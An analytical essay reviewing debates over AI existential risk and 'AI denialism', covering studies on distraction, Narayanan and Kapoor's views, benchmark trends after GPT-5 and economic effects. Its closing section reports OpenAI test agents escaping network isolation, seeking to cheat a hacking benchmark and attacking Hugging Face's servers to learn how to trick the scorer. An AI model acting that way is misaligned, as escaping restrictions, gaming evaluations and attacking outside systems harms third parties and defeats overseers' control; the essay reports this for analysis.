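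People who make this argument also claim that companies steer discussion towards the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. Such agreements would be odd if the company wanted to advertise how dangerous its technology was.

Finally, people who call catastrophic risk a distraction argue that it leads politicians to write laws about future AI and neglect the AI that exists. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did nearly the opposite in 2024, when he signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

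Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. They are right that its supporters haven't shown cause and effect, but their own evidence is thin, consisting mostly of a few American examples and a blog post that tracked measures such as Google searches and funding for AI ethics organisations. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. He and his co-authors also admit that some distraction is possible. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small budget might have to choose between the two goals.

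The argument about motives can also apply to the people who make it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about its future abilities were speculative. Anyone who dismisses OpenAI's warnings because of its financial interest would have to dismiss Meta's reassurances for the same reason. A company's motives matter more when it proposes rules, because a rule that only large companies can afford to follow could protect them from competitors even if the danger is real.

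### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

If talk of extinction distracts the public, people who read about it should worry less about bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

Hoes and Gilardi ran three studies in which some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic. The first study had 3,000 American participants in February 2024. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

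The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on views of present harms. The adjusted p-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce an effect that large, after correcting for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

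| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
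| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result supports the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't recur in the larger third study. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the third study's margin of error on this question at about 0.3 points, so the headlines could have lowered the ratings by 0.2 points, but a fall of 0.4 is unlikely. People in the third study thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

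This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered questions in the same survey. The study also didn't measure what politicians, journalists and funders do. The *Nature* editorial was mainly about politics and business, and a parliamentary committee has more difficulty attending to two issues at once than a person does. Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

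Warnings about extinction may not be very effective. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Critics who focus on AI's present harms therefore have less reason to fear that extinction warnings will win over the public, and campaigners who warn of extinction have a reason to talk about present harms.

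### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since electricity changed almost everything. They later wrote on their site, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it wouldn't have made their point.

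They distinguish four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. People and organisations start using the products, and over time these spread through society. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden leap in what AI can do doesn't produce a sudden leap in its effects.

Electricity is the best example. It did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line, reorganise the work, and change how they hired and trained people before they saw much benefit.

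AI has to pass through the same stages. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People in organisations also know many things that nobody has written down, so an AI can't learn them from text.

Safety concerns slow the process further where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads without killing people.

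Narayanan and Kapoor think this slow process also protects us from AI that pursues the wrong goals. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. An AI that only pretended to be safe would be harder to catch, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on by inspecting the inside of a system and using other AI to watch it. They also expect many human jobs to shift to supervising AI.

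"Denial" is a poor word for Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and worry about mass surveillance, job losses and concentrated power. They also make testable predictions, such as that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events like elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say it is key to track how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks. A sceptic should be able to name evidence like this, though Narayanan and Kapoor weaken the point by saying that evidence probably won't settle the dispute between the two worldviews.

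In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that people can control AI without aligning its goals with theirs.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect employment to change gradually, but a much weaker reason to expect safety. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise, and say their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. An AI that escapes wouldn't have to wait for companies either. The original essay says that AI's risks come mainly from using it rather than developing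 it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Which risks count as speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and that research might tell us. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, so more research wouldn't reduce it to zero.

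The distinction helps in deciding whether to wait for more information, but it isn't a reason to take a risk less seriously. If an asteroid were due next week and nobody could measure its path in time, a 2% chance of impact would deserve as much preparation as a 2% chance of any equally terrible event. So the important question is whether researchers will learn enough about misalignment before somebody builds a dangerous AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual progress to leave time for this, and they want governments to fund research to reduce the uncertainty. If progress is sudden, that research may come too late.

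They also reject calculations that compare what society would lose from a halt with the risk it would remove. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but there is no such record for superintelligence, so experts' estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to precise figures such as 99.5%, but governments still have to judge the risk, because a government that decides not to act is also betting that the risk is low enough.

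Their argument is stronger when they say that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The reviewer at The Argument, who doubted several of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, is one such person. But many laws would fail this test if it were applied strictly. The companies' critics can also reply that they never agreed to take part in the experiment.

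### Resilience or non-proliferation

Non-proliferation means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on openly released models. MIRI's treaty is an extreme version, since it would stop everyone from building the most advanced AI. Resilience means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

Phishing shows why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. An AI asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing. Its developer could stop it from writing persuasive emails, but honest users would lose that use too. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials,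 which would also help against terrorists who don't use AI.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws far faster than a person could. The tools ended up mainly helping defenders, who could test their own systems before attackers did. The transition was still painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their later essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it

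- responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated,
- restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and
- bypasses the normal democratic process.

MIRI's treaty clearly does the first two, though it needn't do the third if legislatures ratify it. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that non-proliferation would last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions delay proliferation by only a few months, they argue, governments should use that time to prepare.

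This is persuasive for harms that a society can survive, but much less so for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They describe most resilience measures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, as useful whatever AI turns out to be. But they admit that some, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing those cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult, because a company can't recall every copy of a model it has released openly.

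Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience also requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies to work together, and that the US federal government is bad at this. They think restrictions on AI companies look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone. This is a fair criticism of American politics, but it also applies to their own plan. If governments fail to prepare, the extra months that restrictions provide become more valuable.

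Their position is compatible with much of what critics of AI's present harms want. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument against early safety laws doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs or damage to the environment. They also want transparency rules, stronger safety nets and taxes on AI companies to support the arts and journalism, which puts their position far from Andreessen's.

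### Human frailty and the chance to stop

Swoboda and colleagues examine another argument, that the real danger is human weakness. On this view, AI causes disasters only when people are careless, malicious or taken in by hype. Society already has good reasons to address those faults, and if it does, it has little need to study whether machines could take over the world.

It is hard to decide what counts as a human weakness. Researchers working separately might publish findings that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. If we call that carelessness too, nearly every disaster involving technology comes from human weakness, and we learn very little from the argument. We would also have to study how AI could take over in order to know which human mistakes to prevent.

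A more hopeful argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is simply not to build one. Richards and colleagues, who called the existential risk an illusion, argue that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that people could change their minds at any point before then. In 2016 Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice if an AI was trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning that misuse of AI could kill many people.

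Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances are nearly worthless, for much the same reasons Russell doubted the off switch. Like Russell, they assume the machine can already outwit people, but a less capable AI might still need its human suppliers for years.

They think the best chance is before anyone builds a superintelligence. But developers would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause in 2023. Pinker's advice, "Don't build one", is also a strange argument against a halt, because it is exactly what MIRI wants governments to agree on. Anyone who finds the advice reassuring should want somebody to be able to enforce it.

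### Why informed people disagree

The evidence suggests that these disputes come mainly from different expectations about how AI will develop, rather than from ignorance or different values. Koçak and colleagues analysed nearly 500 episodes of Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then compared pairs of opposing arguments to find the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. On average, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values.

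The argument between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually, so engineers can add safeguards as they go, much as they made jet engines safer over decades. He expects people to use good AI systems against bad ones. A personal assistant, for example, could block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks it would require flawless software for a hundred years or more, and that humanity would get no second chance after a mistake. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and mostly agree about what AI can currently do, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

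The podcast also shows why sorting people by their view of extinction alone is a mistake. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, told Fridman that current AI was more likely to cause harm because it was unreliable or misused than because it was too capable. Koçak and colleagues classify this view as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about safety.

The percentages are less exact than they look. Fridman chose the guests, who are not a random sample of experts. Language models extracted the arguments and classified the disagreements. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but that doesn't test whether the models classified the disagreements correctly. The reasons people give in public may also not be the ones that convinced them. Even if the percentages are right, they don't show whose forecast is better.

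Field's survey of AI experts found that some thought of AI as a tool that people can control, while others thought of it as an agent that people may be unable to control. This division resembles the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a tool, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect it to pursue its own goals.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to see whether discussion would change their minds. The worried group, all experts in AI or related risks, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%. They spent a long time examining each other's arguments, but neither group moved much towards the other, so ignorance of the other side's case can't fully explain their disagreement. The 22 participants were chosen because they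 disagreed, so their views don't show what experts in general think. A good record on questions about the next few years also doesn't guarantee good judgement about 2100.

The participants also looked for questions that could be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

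## December 2024 to mid-2026: the dispute over whether AI is really advancing

LeCun and Yampolskiy mostly agree about what AI can already do but disagree about what it will do later. Other people think today's AI is a poor product with exaggerated prospects, a view their opponents began calling "AI denialism" in 2025.

### Newton's two camps and Riley's nine groups

In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published on 5 December 2024, Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second group. He didn't call the first group denialists, but in July 2026 he used that word for readers who dismissed the attack on Hugging Face.

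Newton pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. He also kept a file of surprising uses, such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice. This is good evidence against the idea that nobody wants AI, though it doesn't show that AI will keep improving.

Newton accused the first camp of focusing on what AI did worst while engineers improved the best it could do. His main example was Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, who had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered absurdly but GPT-4 later got right. Marcus told Newton that new models often learn the exact examples critics have published but still fail on slight variations.

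In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus rejects both camps. He thinks large language models are wildly overrated but also dangerous, because a system that gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda or help an army choose targets. He is quite confident that adding data and computing power will bring diminishing returns, but not confident enough to risk the human species on it. He wants governments to prepare now even if the chance that he is wrong is only 5%. He also wants a global treaty, which he expects to take about a decade.

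Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, thought Newton had misunderstood the sceptics in general. His *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* lists nine groups, including cognitive scientists who study the limits of machine reasoning, writers who worry about AI art, and the researchers around DAIR. Only the "neo-Luddites", such as the journalist Ed Zitron, come close to the "fake and sucks" view. The teachers on Riley's list believe nearly the opposite, because students wouldn't be tempted to let AI do their thinking for them if it were fake.

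Riley is right about the people, though he admits the list is only his own impression of the movement. The political scientist David Karpf also agreed that AI is real, but argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that the hype is manufactured. Marcus writes in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that Newton still thought his division was fair.

Newton's case is stronger if we treat "fake and sucks" as an argument that circulates among readers rather than any expert's considered view. He conceded that Marcus doesn't hold it, but complained that Marcus's work lends it academic credentials. Some critics of AI had the same worry. Willison (2023) had warned on his blog that calling AI useless destroys critics' credibility with everyone who has found it useful.

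### GPT-5 and talk of a plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, spent months promoting it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) quotes the developer Simon Willison, who called it his new favourite model. Many customers, however, were angry. According to Fortune (2025), some had lost older models they had treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and developers complained that the new one performed worse. Many blamed a "router", which selects the version of the model that answers each question. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

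*GPT-5*, an article on the University of Edinburgh's website, asked whether AI had reached a plateau and suggested that GPT-5's router might be an admission that language models couldn't get much better. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader said that improvements were slowing and less dramatic than in the first few releases.

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport gave the most detailed explanation. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were much better than their predecessors because OpenAI had made them larger and trained them on more text, in a stage called pretraining. Newport argued that this method began to bring diminishing returns after GPT-4. Companies therefore turned to post-training, in which they refine a pretrained model to do better at particular tasks. He compared this to souping up a car instead of building a more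 powerful one. He expected it to yield better products, but no more large leaps.

GPT-5 disappointed people partly because its name led them to compare it with GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, pointed out that the step looked small because OpenAI had released two other strong models, o1 and o3, in between. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scores about 126, o3 147 and GPT-5 150. So about 21 of the 24 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had already come with o3 in April 2025.

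Mounk had published his essay on "AI denialism" on 31 July, a week before the disappointing release. He criticised articles that portray chatbots as incompetent, articles that dismiss AI as a "stochastic parrot", a machine that only predicts likely words, and articles that say its economic impact has been vastly overstated. He has a good answer to the second group, which is that if a chatbot does in seconds what took skilled people weeks, the effect on those people doesn't depend on how it works. The third group hardly deserves to be called denialist, because Mounk himself admits that the promised productivity gains are conspicuously absent.

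### Rosenberg's diagnosis

Louis Rosenberg's *The rise of AI denialism*, which Big Think published in late 2025, proposes a psychological cause for the denial it alleges. Rosenberg is the chief executive of Unanimous AI, whose algorithms imitate biological swarms. He also published a version of the essay in VentureBeat, which describes its guest articles as "neutral" and "non-vested", but the author note there doesn't mention his company. It should have disclosed his business to readers, though having that business doesn't make him wrong.

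He does not promote AI uncritically. He says he has warned about superintelligence for well over a decade, and he argued the side against AI in a 2026 debate that Voices of VR describes.

The first of Rosenberg's three claims is that AI is still improving at a stunning pace. He cites a survey from late 2019 and early 2020 in which computer scientists gave AI a 75% chance of being able to write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list, by 2033. AI could do this and much more years before then. He also says that GPT-5 came first in the 2025 world finals of a university programming contest, with a perfect score. According to OpenAI, however, GPT-5 solved only 11 of the 12 problems, and an unreleased experimental model solved the hardest one.

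Most of this evidence is about the wrong period. The survey shows that experts underestimated progress up to 2025, but the pundits he was answering said progress was ending in 2025. His most relevant example is Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025. The VentureBeat version adds that 85% of organisations in a Deloitte survey had increased their AI investment in 2025, but investment also rises in a bubble. It also cites McKinsey's finding that 20% of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI, but a sceptic could cite the same figure because it suggests that most organisations did not.

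Rosenberg also claims that the public is in the first stage of grief. He says people can't bear to lose "cognitive supremacy" to machines, so they tell themselves that AI is stalling, or that creativity and emotional intelligence will always belong to humans. He replies that commercial artists will lose work to a machine that produces equally good pictures, whether or not it has any inner motivation. That is a good argument about jobs, but it isn't evidence that the public is grieving.

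He offers no psychological evidence for the diagnosis, and it doesn't fit the reaction to GPT-5 well. More than 4,000 users signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, an older model. They were upset at losing some of AI's abilities, so they evidently weren't in denial about them. Moral conviction may better explain other people's hostility, since someone who objects to AI on moral grounds can still believe that it works very well. *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), draws on a working paper about how people come to treat AI as a moral issue.

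Rosenberg's third claim is that denial leaves society unprepared. He worries most about manipulation. An AI assistant with a realistic face could read a person's expression, voice and breathing, learn what persuades her, and adjust its expressions to suit, while she could learn nothing from its face. He thinks only strict regulation would prevent this, and that such regulation is increasingly unlikely. On the podcast Education Futures, he argued that society regulates past risks while ignoring future ones, as it did with social media.

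### The replies from Bender and Stevens

Bender replied in January 2026. She objected that Rosenberg argues with unnamed "pundits" and "influencers", and that the word "denialism" portrays critics as frightened, badly informed or engaged in wishful thinking. In her view, critics understand the industry's claims but reject its premises that "AI" is a single thing, that it is inevitable, and that it will bring unlimited productivity.

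She also answers Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had complained on a podcast that critics were staying out of the conversation about reducing AI's harms. Bender points to *The AI Con*, her book with Alex Hanna, which tries to change what that conversation is about. Bender and Hanna want people to discuss who profits from these systems and who is harmed by them, and they want data and labour regulation that restrains the companies. Mollick had invited critics to test AI on the hardest possible tasks, but Bender declined, saying it isn't her job to do the companies' testing.

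This is a strong reply to Rosenberg's third claim, because people who organise against data centres and campaign for labour laws are preparing for AI, even if not for the future he expects. It also answers the grief theory, at least for Bender and her allies, because they give political reasons for what they do. It doesn't answer his first claim, though. Bender is entitled to refuse to test AI without pay, but somebody has to test it before anyone can know whether it is getting better.

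Bender's argument that AI isn't one thing doesn't do much to answer Rosenberg's evidence either. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that John McCarthy and his colleagues coined the term for a grant proposal, and that it now covers protein-folding software, chess programs, face matching and language models. She is right that success in one of these is little evidence of success in the others. But Rosenberg's evidence is mostly about language models, which people can test separately, and a single language model can now translate, write software and solve mathematical problems.

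Richard Stevens, a lawyer, replied in Mind Matters, a site that openly favours "human exceptionalism". He accused Rosenberg of poisoning the well, or discrediting people in advance so that nobody listens to their arguments. He noted that Rosenberg shifts from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, an ordinary reaction to unpleasant news. He also found that the essay names no denialist. Its one relevant link leads to an article quoting an OpenAI co-founder who admitted to problems with a new chatbot.

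Stevens's point about denial and denialism shows that the grief theory fails as an argument, since a frightened person can still be right. His charge that Rosenberg is poisoning the well is only partly fair, because Rosenberg gives evidence and answers some objections about creativity. Stevens also worries that a fight over the label will stop the two sides from working together on AI ethics and crime.

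He also gives examples of what would count as denialism, including the claim that AI systems never improve. Neither he nor Bender says whether the systems had kept improving after GPT-5, so neither reply addresses Rosenberg's first claim.

### Whether progress had stalled

On that claim Rosenberg was right. The table compares GPT-5 with the highest later scores found for three measures.

| Measure | GPT-5, August 2025 | Later model |
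|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | about 3.5 hours | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles solved | 9.9% | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the rate nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. GPT-5 therefore arrived during a period of fast progress, which continued at about the same speed afterwards.

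These results also cast doubt on Newport's explanation. He was right that companies had changed their methods, but he expected the new methods to bring smaller improvements. Epoch notes that progress sped up at roughly the same time as reasoning models rose and companies made greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. This correlation doesn't prove that the new methods caused the faster progress, but it is evidence against his prediction.

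The index has limits. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, explains that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 therefore means that the gap between it and GPT-5 is a little smaller than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not that it is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch also recalculates all the scores when it adds models and tests, so they can shift by a few points. September's models are also no longer the newest, since Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* already recommends the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

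METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the result for Claude Mythos Preview shows a large improvement but not its exact size. A company can't necessarily hand over two days of any employee's work to a model with a 16-hour horizon, because the model fails half the time at that length and most of METR's tasks involve software.

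In the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a model must work out a visual rule from a few examples. François Chollet, whom Riley lists among the scientific sceptics, designed the original ARC test to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. When GPT-5 came out, it scored lower than xAI's Grok 4, so Grok 4's 16%, reported in *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, is the fairer starting point. Six months later, Google announced a verified score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The official test puzzles aren't public, which limits Marcus's objection that models learn the published examples. But companies can train on similar puzzles, and skill at puzzles may not carry over to other tasks.

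Marcus also objected that companies didn't find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, whatever the benchmarks showed, but some programmers soon did. In January 2026 Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to have crossed a line that made many harder coding problems possible to solve. One programmer's impression is weak evidence, but Willison was on Riley's list of sceptics and thought the description suited him (Willison 2024), so he is a good example of a sceptic who responds to evidence.

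In August 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that AI progress had plateaued, because GPT-5 was only slightly better than o3. By the autumn of 2026, anyone who still said that AI had stopped improving was rejecting evidence, which fits Stevens's definition of denialism.

### Better models and modest effects

The sceptics have much better evidence about what AI achieves outside tests. In *Is AI-generated 'workslop' to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* (September 2025), Nolan discussed an MIT report that found most companies had seen no return on their AI projects. "Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but that colleagues have to fix.

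A randomized trial published in 2026 tested whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. Participants attempted a series of tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Language models do well on written biology tests, so the result is a reason not to assume that a model with high scores can make a beginner competent in the lab. But the trial had only 153 participants, and four people completed the series with AI compared with five without it. The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, and it used models from mid-2025.

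Software should be an easier case because it needs no laboratory. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* describes a similar gap in business. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Because this figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, it could stay flat even if companies that already benefited were benefiting more. Competition can also hide gains. If every company in an industry cuts its costs, customers may get lower prices while profits stay the same.

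Benchmark scores and economic effects can diverge because a benchmark usually measures one step of a job. Suppose writing code is a share *s* of the work behind a software release, and AI makes that step *k* times as fast without changing anything else. The number of releases is then multiplied by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

A 180% rise in coding activity means *k* = 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, the formula gives 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), which is about 1.3, or 30% more releases. The 36% is an invented figure, chosen to reproduce the economists' result, and their data may have another explanation. But the example shows how a large gain in one step can become a small gain in total output. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. Downloads might not rise at all, since users have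 no more time to try new programs.

Reliability matters too. If a job has ten steps and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only about 35% of the time. Someone then has to find the mistakes, and if that takes as long as doing the work, the employer gains nothing. Benchmark scores count correct answers but don't include the time spent finding the wrong ones.

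Organisations also change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*. Mounk gives the example of medicine, where strict rules and doctors' interest in keeping their jobs have limited the use of AI in diagnosis.

All of these obstacles could be temporary. AI agents may learn to review and test code in addition to writing it, which would raise *s* in the formula, and an AI that is right 99% of the time at each step would finish the ten-step job 90% of the time. Weak economic effects in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that AI had stopped advancing, though they are good evidence of what it was worth that year. Conversely, an employer can't use Epoch's index to decide whether to buy a chatbot.

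### What capability denial asks for

If AI barely works, people shouldn't use it, investors and governments shouldn't pay for it, and nobody needs to prepare for more powerful versions. These demands are more reasonable in some cases than in others.

Refusing to adopt AI does little harm when the refusal is easy to reverse. A hospital that waits for better evidence before buying diagnostic software can buy it next year. But the reasons for refusing can go out of date quickly. Mounk criticises the *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" in an essay while admitting that she had never used ChatGPT. She would need to use it to judge how well it works, though not to object to its effects on lonely people.

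The case for withdrawing investment and public subsidy depends more on prices than on capability. Marcus and Zitron both doubt that the industry can earn back what it spends. They could be right even if the models keep improving, because competitors may sell something equally good for less. Mounk's own comparison with the internet supports their case. As he points out, the internet transformed the economy after the dot-com crash of 2000, but people who had bought shares in the companies that failed still lost money. A government that offers tax breaks for a data centre should likewise ask what the public will get in return, which rising benchmark scores don't show.

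The hardest demand to defend is that society spend no effort on future systems. Newport came close to making it when he told readers that, at least for now, they could safely turn their attention from technology executives' claims to things that mattered more in their lives. That may be good advice for someone tired of the news, but it would have been bad advice for a regulator, because the models improved greatly within a year and laws take longer than that to write. Rosenberg's warning about being unprepared applies to this demand but not to Marcus, who shared Newport's doubts about the technology and still wanted governments to start negotiating a treaty.

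## July to December 2026: denial of risk after AI agents broke into outside systems

Capability denial became harder to defend in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Risk denial continued, though, and by September the president of the United States was calling the danger a hoax.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack by giving agents software to attack. It meant to keep most of the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around both restrictions. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, which OpenAI was running with weaker safeguards than it gives the models it sells.

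OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they found a method that produced the right answers. But some had read about the test online and concluded that the scoring software would reject answers they got by cheating. Many then joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

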